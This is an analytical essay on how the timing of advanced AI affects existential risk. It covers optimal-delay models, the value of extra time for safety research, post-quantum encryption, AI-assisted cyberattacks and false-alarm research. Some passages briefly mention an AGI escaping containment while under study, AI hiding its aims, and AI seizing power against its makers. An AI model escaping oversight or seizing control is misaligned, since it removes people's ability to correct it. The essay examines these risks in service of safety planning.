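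To see how the two risks trade off, suppose the world must pass through a dangerous transition that takes 20 years at the present speed. Until it ends, other dangers add a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year. The transition adds 1% a year at that speed, and ζ is 1.5.

| Speed | Length of transition | Step hazard per year | State hazard per year | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 20 years | 1% | 0.1% | 19.7% |
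| About a third | 58 years | 0.2% | 0.1% | 16.1% |
| A tenth | 200 years | 0.03% | 0.1% | 23.1% |

The middle row is the safest speed. To find it, write b for the constant state hazard and c × v^ζ for the step hazard. X is then proportional to b/v + c × v^(ζ − 1), which is smallest when

c × v^ζ = b/(ζ − 1)

When ζ is 1.5, the step hazard should be twice the state hazard. In this example, the step hazard is ten times the state hazard at the present speed, so the world is moving too fast. At a tenth of that speed, it would be moving too slowly and would spend two centuries exposed to nuclear war and the other state risks.

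The passage that 2PM reprints from the paper implies that zero growth is never the safest choice when there is state risk, but that a world already moving faster than the safest speed would reduce its risk by slowing down. This doesn't support 2PM's much stronger conclusion that slowing down is "structurally misguided" and that people escape risk by outrunning it.

### How long is it worth waiting?

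The trade-off looks different if AI is a single step that people could take at any time. Let r be the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity, and P the chance that AI built after t years of waiting is safe. Assume that safe AI would end the other dangers and that unsafe AI would be fatal. Then

chance of success = e^(−rt) × P

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and it falls as t grows. The second rises if people are learning how to build AI safely. Write P′ for the yearly increase in P. Differentiating shows that the chance of success is changing at a rate of

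e^(−rt) × (P′ − rP)

This is positive as long as P′/P is greater than r. So waiting is worthwhile until the proportional yearly gain in the chance of success falls to the background extinction rate.

Suppose the chance that AI turns out unsafe, q, falls by 10% of its current value each year, and the background rate is 0.1%. P is 1 − q and rises by 0.1q a year, so the time to stop waiting is when

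0.1q/(1 − q) = 0.001

which gives a q of just under 1%. If q starts at 10%, reaching that point takes about 23 years, and the chance of success rises from 90% to almost 97%. Waiting longer than that loses a little each year, but slowly. The delay would have to exceed a century before humanity was worse off than if it had built the AI at once.

The threshold depends on how the background rate compares with the speed of safety progress.

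| Yearly fall in q | Threshold with 0.1% background risk | Threshold with 1% background risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 2% | 4.8% | 33.3% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 50% |

The second column of thresholds may be the relevant one for a government that fears for its own survival. If it sees a 1% chance each year that an enemy will destroy it, and safety is improving by 10% a year, it would rationally build AI that had a 9% chance of killing everyone. Humanity would do better to wait until that chance had fallen to 1%.

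Oddly, the model implies that if safety research stalled completely while AI still had a 60% chance of proving fatal, it would be best to build AI immediately, because waiting would add background risk without any benefit. This follows from the assumption that only AI can ever reduce the other dangers. In reality, people can make nuclear war or an engineered pandemic less likely by other means, and a long wait then adds less risk.

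### How large are the other dangers?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged that the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of creating it. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of alien civilisations, so something must usually prevent life from spreading visibly through space. It probably isn't AI that takes over and colonises the universe, since such an AI would be as visible as the civilisation that built it. If the obstacle is still ahead of us, it is probably some other danger, perhaps one that nobody has thought of, and waiting is riskier than Bostrom supposed. But the obstacle may be behind us. If the hard part is the origin of life, for example, we can't infer anything about our future from the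 absence of visible aliens.

McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the dangers numerically. For risks other than AI, it uses Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe per century.

| Danger | Kind of risk | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | State | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | State | 1 in 10,000 |
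| Nuclear war | State | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | State | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | State | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | Step | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | Step | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | Step | 1 in 50 |
| AI | Step | 1 in 10 |

The state risks add up to about 0.003% a year. McAleese guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower that chance by one percentage point. On those figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

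The other step risks make the comparison closer. Together they come to about 8% over the century, nearly as much as Ord's 10% for AI. If superintelligence came first and were safe, it could help people through the other step risks, such as engineered pandemics. McAleese considered this the strongest argument for hurrying, but noted that hurrying also leaves less time to make the AI safe. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is about 0.08% a year, still much less than one percentage point. Adding the state risks brings the total close to the 0.1% used in the waiting example above.

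McAleese's estimate that the risk falls by one percentage point a year is the roughest of these figures. It assumes that the risk falls in a straight line and reaches almost zero after 50 years. A reviewer of the project was very sceptical, because going from 2% to 1% should take far longer than going from 50% to 49% unless the number of researchers grows exponentially. McAleese replied that more researchers and more relevant research would cancel out the diminishing returns, but conceded that the estimate might have given them too little weight. The reviewer also questioned the assumption that safe AI would remove all the other risks. If it removed only some of them, people would lose less by waiting for it.

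Suppose the reviewer is right about the straight line, and the risk falls each year by 2% of whatever remains. It still drops by one percentage point in the first year, from 50% to 49%. After 50 years it is about 18%, whereas McAleese's line has reached zero by then. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting remains worthwhile until the risk from AI is down to 4.8%, which takes nearly 120 years. Each year of delay therefore reduces the risk by less than the year before, but in this case the best wait is longer than with the straight line.

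## How much does extra time help safety research?

The calculations about waiting depend on how fast the risk from AI falls during the wait. McAleese guessed one percentage point a year, and nobody has measured the true rate. An extra year lowers the risk only if people use it for something useful, such as working out how to give an AI the aims its makers intend (called alignment) or how to detect when an AI is hiding its aims.

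If AI arrives later, the extra time can help safety research because more people can join the field and learn the subject. Researchers also have time to reach results that depend on earlier ones. And they learn more about what the dangerous systems will look like, so they waste less effort on the wrong problems.

Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls continuously at a yearly rate k. After t years it is

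risk = 20% × e^(−kt)

| Yearly rate of fall | Risk after ten years | Reduction in the first year | Reduction in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 5% | 12.1% | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 10% | 7.4% | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 20% | 2.7% | 3.6 points | 0.6 points |

Two people could agree on today's risk and on a ten-year delay, yet one could expect the delay to remove almost two thirds of the danger while the other expected it to remove less than a tenth. (If the risk falls by 10% in one step each year, it is 7.0% after ten years instead of 7.4%.)

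### Work that more people can't speed up

*A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) argues that some safety research can't be sped up by hiring more researchers. If only the total hours worked mattered, a company could hire ten times as many researchers and wouldn't need the extra time.

Soares imagines that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them all in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that can be done in parallel but take 25 years each, however many people join in. If AGI is 26 years away, researchers finish with a year to spare. If somebody brings AGI forward by two years, they don't finish, even if doing so also completes the other 900 person-years of work. Soares used the example to argue against colleagues who justify making AI more capable by what they learn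 about safety along the way.

In his example, delay helps only if it moves AGI's arrival past year 25. If AGI was due in five years and comes in 15, the four long pieces are still unfinished and the ten extra years haven't prevented the disaster. A smooth curve like the ones in the table can still be a reasonable forecast, because nobody knows how long the slowest piece will take. If researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding the last missing result, the chance that it is still missing falls by 10% a year, even though the danger itself would drop all at once when they found it.

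Soares expects theory, such as finding the right concepts for thinking about minds, to be the slowest part. In the worst case, no one can get past the confusions of a half-finished theory until a new generation of researchers has grown up with it, which is how he reads the history of quantum physics. Observing how existing models behave is much easier to divide among many people. With good enough tools for looking inside an AI, many researchers could study how it thinks, though he doubts this would happen in practice. He also finds that talented newcomers each tend to set off in a new direction, so a team four times as large doesn't finish in a quarter of the time.

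A commenter on Soares's essay objected that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential. Engineering is easier to speed up by adding people, as governments have shown in wartime. Another commenter replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, but that many engineers could help once someone had worked out how to do it in principle.

If Soares is right, the field may not be doing the work that most needs extra years. In the discussion of Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research looked at the 32 highest-rated posts about AI from 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish. Roughly seven reported experiments and none reported theoretical research. Oliver Habryka, another participant, thought this definition of theory was far too narrow, and counted Redwood itself among the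 leading theoretical groups. Even so, extra staff could speed up experiments on current models, so a field that mostly runs such experiments would gain less from a delay than Soares's example suggests.

The limit on how many people can usefully work at once may also change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the people and computers available or the means of dividing, coordinating and combining their work. Anthropic's teams of AI agents improve the second, because they let one project use more computing power at once. Better teams of agents could speed up safety research, but they would also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. If making AI safe involves more slow, sequential steps than building it, safety research will speed up less.

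### What to do early and what to leave until later

Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked when an hour of work does the most good. One reason to work later is that people see distant dangers poorly. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then learn that a different part of AI mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have been a better use of her time. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research is worth less than a tenth as much when done early as when done later.

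Other work is better done early. If the field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting course sooner saves more effort. A researcher who trains early has more years to use the training. Recruitment also compounds, and Ord thought one hour spent on it early could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

Ord's last reason for starting early, like Soares's, is that some research has to go through many stages in order. He was less certain of this than of anything else on his list. Based on examples from business, he thought the head start would be a couple of years at most, whereas it is 25 years in Soares's toy model. If Ord's figure is closer, most research on specific dangers can wait until those dangers are near, and the main benefit of a long delay is that the field has longer to grow.

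In 2014, when surveyed experts expected human-level AI in about 2040 or 2050, Ord recommended concentrating on growth and direction for the next ten years, with more research on specific dangers in the decades after that. Those ten years ended in 2024, so if AI arrives before 2030, the later research will have had a few years instead of decades. A delay would then be especially useful, because each extra year would come when the danger was close enough to study and the field was larger than ever.

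In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with about a one-in-five chance that it comes within five years. So a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its expected value, and he thinks people who work on AI risk probably do too few such projects. When Ord met Allan Dafoe around 2016, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also argues that each person doing direct safety research makes more difference now, because fewer people work on safety than will later. This partly offsets his point about distant dangers.

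### Before and after the system exists

Researchers can study a dangerous system best once it exists, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) bases a model on this. Before AGI is built, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they don't know which algorithms will matter. Once AGI is built, they can run it in a confined setting, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers run out of easy problems.

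He gives each stage a length and a rate. The table applies one of his sets of rates to a risk that is 20% five years before AGI exists.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end | Reduction per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 5 years | 5% | 15.5% | 0.9 points |
| First study of the real system | 0.3 years | 70% | 10.8% | 4.7 points in under four months |
| Fast progress continues | 1 year | 25% | 8.1% | 2.7 points |
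| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 6.3% | 0.4 points |
| Fundamental research | First 10 years | 2% | 5.1% | 0.1 points |

With these rates, the last year before AGI exists lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points, and the first year afterwards lowers it by 6.7, about eight times as much. Bostrom's paper also has versions with an early rate of 10%, in which the first year after AGI lowers the risk about four times as much as the last year before.

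An earlier arrival of AGI followed by a pause can therefore be safer than a later arrival without one. If AGI first exists in five years and companies start using it at once, the risk is 15.5%. If it first exists in four years and they study it for a year before using it, the risk is 9.3%, even though they start using it on the same day.

Bostrom assumed these rates rather than measuring them. A little evidence suggests that stronger systems can be easier to study. A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that people mostly understand what the parts of large image networks trained on photographs detect, but can't work this out for a small network trained on handwritten digits. Understanding what part of an image network detects is still far from knowing a superintelligence's goals.

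Soares thinks the idea that alignment has to wait for AGI is harmful because it gives people a reason to build AGI sooner. If alignment needs a theory that takes decades to develop, a year with the real system won't produce it. A burst of safety research on a finished AGI also depends on somebody being able to hold that AGI back. A rival might release its own system, or the AGI might try to escape while researchers are studying it. Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. He also expects that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall, for example because specialised AI helps people make biological weapons.

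Time can also help people find out whether a system is safe, even if it doesn't make the system safer. Bostrom's paper adds safety tests to eight versions of the model, in which the decision-maker doesn't initially know how dangerous the AGI is. In one version, the tests lead her to wait a year and a half longer on average, and the risk at launch falls from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they lead her to launch two years sooner, and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. She is better off by her own standards in both cases, but in the second she uses what she learns to get AGI sooner.

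### Why Bostrom recommends such short waits

Bostrom's recommended launch dates answer a different question from how to make catastrophe least likely. He asks what would be best for people alive today, nearly all of whom will otherwise die of ageing or disease. In his simplest calculation, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if it cures ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once gives them a longer life on average when

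(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

Bostrom's model compares the safety gained by delaying AGI with the deaths that happen during the delay. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait is about eight months, when the risk is still 18.6%. With the same starting risk and much the same rate of progress, the best wait is about 30 years if the aim is for humanity to survive and the only drawback of waiting is a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes. His early launch dates therefore don't imply that delay does little for safety. Bostrom left the question of how to minimise existential risk for later work.

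### Estimates of what a year is worth

Matthew Barnett, who describes himself as leaning towards faster development, expects a delay to help very little. In the discussion of Grace's essay, he put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at roughly 4% and doubted that a one-year pause would reduce it much. He thinks safety research depends on seeing how new technology behaves in the real world, and that a pause would prevent this.

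Greenblatt answered with a more specific proposal, in which companies would pause only once AI could do all the work relevant to safety, and only if takeoff would otherwise be fast. They could still put existing systems to new uses, so researchers would keep learning from them. He thought a two-year pause like this would cut the risk of AI seizing power against its makers' wishes by about a half, or perhaps a third. He put that risk at about 30%, so by his estimates the pause would lower it by 10 to 15 percentage points, or 5 to 7.5 points per year.

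This is far more than McAleese's one point a year, mainly because of the timing. Greenblatt thinks AI could go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them in less than a year, possibly under four months. Companies would by default devote perhaps 3% to 20% of their effort in that period to safety. A two-year pause with most of the effort on safety would give researchers about ten times as long, with about ten times as much effort at any given time. A two-year delay in 2015 could not have had the same effect because such systems didn't exist.

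Greenblatt also said he would accept a year's delay if it reduced existential risk by about 0.1 percentage points. That figure is his threshold for accepting the delay, not an estimate of its benefit. In the same thread, he said that a well-timed pause of five years or less could easily cut the risk by a huge amount, and that a cut of half felt about right to him. If deaths from ordinary causes were the only downside of delay, he would accept a year for a reduction of as little as 0.002 points.

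Habryka thought that even 0.1% was far too high a risk to take to get AGI a year sooner. He would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted it, and guessed that society's limit was nearer 0.01%. Greenblatt said he was imagining a world where the United States was already taking strong action and had delayed AI by many years. He guessed that each year in that world there would be about a 1% chance of a shock that might leave AI under less careful control. His 0.1% was partly meant to guard against such a shock, so it doesn't apply directly to a world without those precautions.

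A commenter on Soares's essay thought the important period runs from when people understand the basic shape of the systems that will lead to AGI to when AI becomes strongly superintelligent. The commenter estimated that each doubling of that period might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. If a delay stretched it from five years to ten, each extra year would be worth 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, a small fraction of Greenblatt's estimate. Someone else replied that people will probably build superintelligence before they understand its basic shape, in which case there would be no such period to lengthen.

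### The rate in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can observe the risk directly, so any estimate of the real rate must rely on indirect signs. The easiest to count is the number of people working on the problem. AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, with roughly 600 of the latter in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The number of technical staff has grown by about 21% a year since 2010.

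These counts are rough because they leave out many academics and Chinese groups and include some people at the listed organisations who work on other things. Growth may soon speed up. Programmes that train AI safety researchers expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete fellowships in 2026. If a tenth of them found jobs in technical safety research, the number of people working in it would grow by a third or more.

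At 21% a year, the total amount of safety research ever done doubles about every 3.6 years. Nobody knows how much each doubling lowers the risk, but Greenblatt's estimate allows a rough guess. He expects that ten times as long with ten times the effort, a hundredfold increase, would cut the risk by a third to a half. That increase is between six and seven doublings, so each one would remove roughly 6% to 10% of the remaining risk. If this also holds for the ordinary growth of the field, the remaining risk falls by about 2% to 3% a year, and a 20% risk would still be 15% to 17% after ten years.

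This calculation is crude, and Greenblatt doesn't make it himself. It counts work on today's models as equal to work on the dangerous ones, which probably overvalues the work on today's models, and it leaves out everything researchers had learned before the pause. It also depends on the field continuing to grow. If the number of researchers stopped rising now, the next doubling of total research would take about five years and the one after that about ten.

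Research into making AI more capable has sped up, and METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, is growing far faster than the safety field. Risk doesn't rise in proportion to task length, so subtracting one growth rate from the other wouldn't show how much the risk is changing. But AI systems are changing quickly, and a safety method that works on this year's models may not work on next year's. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. So the risk could rise even in a year when researchers learn a great deal.

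AI could speed up safety research, as Bostrom and Greenblatt both expect. So far it seems better suited to capabilities research, because a computer can't check whether a safety method will hold up against a much more capable system. In one example of AI doing safety research, it designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless. If AI is still poor at safety research when AGI arrives, the burst of progress that Bostrom expects will be smaller, and people will have to do more of the work, which will take them longer.

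## Is extra time used when a predicted danger comes late?

If AI arrives later than forecast, companies and governments will have more time to prepare, as will safety researchers. Companies could secure their computers and governments could write rules, or both could take the delay as a sign that nothing is going to happen. Nobody can yet observe how people act when a predicted AI catastrophe comes late. But experts warned of two other digital dangers long in advance, and we know a fair amount about how organisations used that time.

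### Quantum computers and encryption

Encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that exploits the physics of very small particles, could solve them quickly. Nobody has publicly demonstrated one that large, but an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and read them once one exists. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, therefore argued that organisations should switch to new encryption methods before such a machine is built, and earlier still if their data must stay secret for a long time.

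According to what people now call Mosca's inequality, an organisation is in trouble if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years its data must stay secret, y is the number of years it needs to change its systems, and z is the number of years until the machine exists.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for ten years, changing its systems takes eight, and the machine is 15 years away. The first two periods add up to 18 years, three more than the hospital has. It finishes the change seven years before the machine arrives, but some records are still exposed. A record sent under the old method in year seven must stay secret until year 17, and an eavesdropper who copied it can read it in year 15. The same is true of anything sent between years five and eight.

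| | Work starts | Work ends | Last old-style message must stay secret until | Machine arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | Now | Year 8 | Year 18 | Year 15 | 3 years short |
| Machine 5 years late | Now | Year 8 | Year 18 | Year 20 | 2 years to spare |
| Machine and work both 5 years late | Year 5 | Year 13 | Year 23 | Year 20 | 3 years short |

The delay gives the hospital enough time only if it starts work fairly soon. It could wait two years and finish just in time, but if it waits the full five, it is three years short again. The time it gains is the machine's delay minus the delay in its own work. If it puts off the work for longer than the machine is delayed, it ends up worse off than if the machine had come on time.

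Mosca's paper gave quantum computers a one in seven chance of breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, by 2026 and an even chance by 2031, so by that forecast they aren't late. Recent advances in hardware and software have brought a possible attack nearer, according to *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it*, from Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of the world's web traffic. This case therefore shows how people treat a distant danger with an uncertain date, which is close to the situation with AI but not quite the same as a danger that comes later than forecast.

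Specialists used the time well. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked researchers to submit cryptographic methods that could resist a quantum computer, and it accepted 69 proposals for the first round. Other researchers then spent years trying to break them. In 2022 one of them broke a finalist called Rainbow over a weekend on a laptop, and two others broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024. If organisations had needed to switch in 2016, they would have had no standard to adopt and might have rushed into a method that could be broken on a laptop.

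Adoption of the new methods has been uneven. Cloudflare (2025) announced in late October that most human traffic with its network was using post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The share was 73% by December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Both figures cover only the step in which two computers agree on a secret key. The certificates that prove a website's identity still use the old methods.

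That order makes sense under Mosca's inequality. An eavesdropper can decrypt a recorded conversation many years later, so x can be large for key agreement. But to impersonate a website, an attacker has to forge the certificate during the conversation, so x is close to zero and the website's owner has longer to act.

A few companies made most of this progress, because an update to one browser or one large network protects huge numbers of people without those people having to do anything. Organisations that had to change their own systems did much less. In a July survey by DigiCert (2026), 87% said they were planning, testing or implementing the new methods, but deployment had risen by only two percentage points in a year. DigiCert sells security products and benefits if customers feel they are behind, but it would be surprising if so many organisations had finished the work and told the survey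 otherwise.

### The danger that came first

The most urgent threat to the old encryption turned out to be weaknesses in its underlying mathematics rather than a quantum computer. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found such weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods. NIST's post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses.

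So z should be the time until somebody breaks the encryption by any method, and a quantum computer is only one possible method. An organisation that put off the work because it saw no such machine was using the wrong date. Preparing for quantum computers also protected organisations against a danger they had probably never considered.

Several deadlines for switching to quantum-resistant encryption are now earlier. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order earlier in 2026 brought forward the federal government's deadline. Cloudflare (2026) says it brought forward its own deadline because of research that AI has accelerated.

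| Organisation | Previous deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | 2035 | 2030 |
| Cloudflare | 2029 | 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Several years away | First half of 2027 |

These organisations found that they could plan to go faster, so they had evidently chosen their previous dates partly by how urgent the danger seemed. That suggests there was slack during the wait. However, Cloudflare had already worked on the problem for almost a decade, and a company that started from nothing in December 2026 could hardly promise to finish in 2027. The new dates are also only promises so far.

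The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in July 2026 that this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the breaking of codes (quoted in Willison 2026). The world was already moving to new algorithms, and AI could test them before everybody depended on them. If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2015, defenders would have had no standards to replace the old ones. In this fairly clear case, a later arrival made a danger smaller because people had spent the intervening years working on replacements.

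Organisations may have to change their encryption again after they finish migrating. A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. Otto reports that the company found no practical way to break them but was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. In its advisory, the US National Security Agency (NSA) accordingly stressed that organisations should be able to replace their encryption easily, whichever algorithm they use. For dangers that nobody can predict in detail, building this kind of flexibility is probably a better use of extra time than preparing for one particular attack.

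### AI-assisted cyberattacks

In February 2018, 26 researchers warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) that attackers would use AI to do work that had previously required skilled people. At the time, a criminal could send a crude fraudulent email to millions of people or a convincing one to only a few, because writing a convincing one meant researching the victim. The researchers expected AI to weaken this trade-off and to help attackers find software flaws and choose targets.

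"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, so its horizon ended in early 2023. It identified no publicly documented attack that used AI, but cited a survey of people at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% expected one within 12 months.

The sharp rise came in autumn 2026, more than three years after the horizon had passed. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It would be unfair to call this a failed forecast, because criminals and spies had used AI before then, and Brundage and colleagues had cautioned that some of their scenarios might not be possible within five years. But an organisation that read the warning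 in 2018 had more than eight years to prepare.

Many organisations did not prepare. Attackers run software built for security testers, using either cheap open models or better ones that resellers give them access to illegally. AI agents then search a target quickly and thoroughly for a way in. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses they exploit is new, but an agent can find in minutes a password key left exposed in a system that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency's technical account, Kris B and Ellen's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, advises organisations on how to defend themselves. Martin quotes its conclusion that good practice can prevent nearly everything the NCSC has seen.

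Good practice here means measures that security experts have recommended for decades, such as installing updates. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues complained that most users were still vulnerable to simple attacks on outdated systems, even though the problem had long been common knowledge. In a scenario they imagined, AI kept supplying a criminal program with new ways to break into computers. Fully updated machines mostly resisted the program, but older phones and household devices did not.

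The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, described much the same problem in November 2026, blaming vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes the exposure of British organisations to "tech on the cheap". Fixing old systems costs money now to prevent an attack that may never come, and the longer no attack comes, the easier it is to postpone the work again.

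The NCSC sees a skewed sample, though. Organisations that prepared will mostly keep attackers out and have no incident to report. Attackers also choose easy targets, so nearly all the successful attacks could be preventable even if most organisations had used their eight years well. A fair test would also count the organisations that weren't breached, which the agency's account doesn't include.

Software makers have also been fixing flaws, and AI is helping people find and fix them faster. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. In early November, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered flaws. But much of this repair work has been happening in 2026, with attackers close behind. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* warned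 organisations to get ready for updates that would address "decades of technical debt", meaning old shortcuts that eventually have to be fixed.

Later warnings had shorter horizons and were more accurate. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, told organisations that they had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The rise in attacks began in September. A hospital or water company that had neglected its computers for years could do little to fix them in three months.

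Encryption went better than everyday security partly because fewer people had to act. When Cloudflare or a browser maker changes its key agreement, its users get the protection automatically, but every hospital has to update its own old machines. Brundage and colleagues noticed the same advantage in spam filters, where one company's improvements protect all its customers.

Both situations could occur with AI. A small number of companies build the most capable models, so a good way of controlling them could spread quickly if those companies adopted it. But protecting against people who misuse AI requires action by many thousands of organisations, and experience with cyberattacks suggests that many of them would not use the extra years to prepare.

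### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

A delay may do harm if an early warning makes people ignore later ones. The best evidence on this comes from weather forecasting. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and researchers have tested whether people become less careful in places with more false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated how an area's false-alarm ratio, the share of its warnings that no tornado followed, affected casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Their statistical model controlled for other influences on casualties. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, roughly the usual difference between areas, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher.

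Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms did about as much harm as longer warning times did good. They concluded that the weather service couldn't reduce casualties by issuing warnings more readily, because the harm from extra false alarms would cancel out the benefit. People who warn about AI may face a similar choice. Predicting an early date gives the public longer to prepare if they believe it, but may make them less likely to believe the next warning.

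This study measured deaths and injuries, so it doesn't show directly whether people ignored the warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the model missed. Surveys measure people's behaviour more directly, but their results conflict. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people took less protective action in counties with higher false-alarm ratios. But a county's actual ratio didn't predict what its residents believed the ratio to be, so it isn't clear how the actual ratio could have affected their behaviour.

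JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found no such effect in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which used four surveys with a total of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a person's county predicted whether they took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. One weakness of the study is that people's survey answers may not match what they do in a storm.

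An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers can set the number of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide, night after night, whether to treat a town's roads against ice. A computer advised them, giving some participants more false alarms than others. LeClerc and Joslyn found some evidence that a high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Giving participants the probability of freezing helped more, since they followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

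These studies suggest that false alarms can do harm, but they don't support the assumption that one failed prediction will make everyone stop listening. The warnings studied are also quite different from warnings about AI. Someone in Oklahoma may hear many tornado warnings, each of which proves true or false within the hour, and taking shelter takes a few minutes. Warnings about AI concern something that has never happened, they take years to check, and acting on them could cost billions of dollars. People who can't judge the danger for themselves may rely more on the forecaster's record, in which case a missed date would do more damage than the tornado studies imply.

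The experiment with icy roads suggests an easy precaution, which is to make sure the public hears a forecast's probability as well as its date. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2028 hasn't raised a false alarm if 2028 passes without it, provided that the public heard the 20%. Much of the public heard only the year from *AI 2027*.

### AI policy after August 2025

Governments had a chance to relax about AI in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed many users and David Sacks declared the "Doomer narratives" wrong. Doubts about rapid AI progress lasted until roughly the following spring, when forecasters began moving their predicted dates earlier again. In those months, politicians weakened or delayed several AI measures but also adopted others.

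In September 2025, seven weeks after Sacks's post, California adopted a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a similar law in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months to the EU AI Act's strict rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants. Its main reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models matter more for catastrophic risk. They had started to apply in August 2025, and the proposal didn't postpone them.

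On 11 December 2025, US President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Its stated reasons were the burden of complying with 50 different sets of rules and a race with foreign adversaries for supremacy in AI. The race argument is nearly the opposite of an argument based on slow progress, because a race matters only if the technology is important and rivals might develop it soon.

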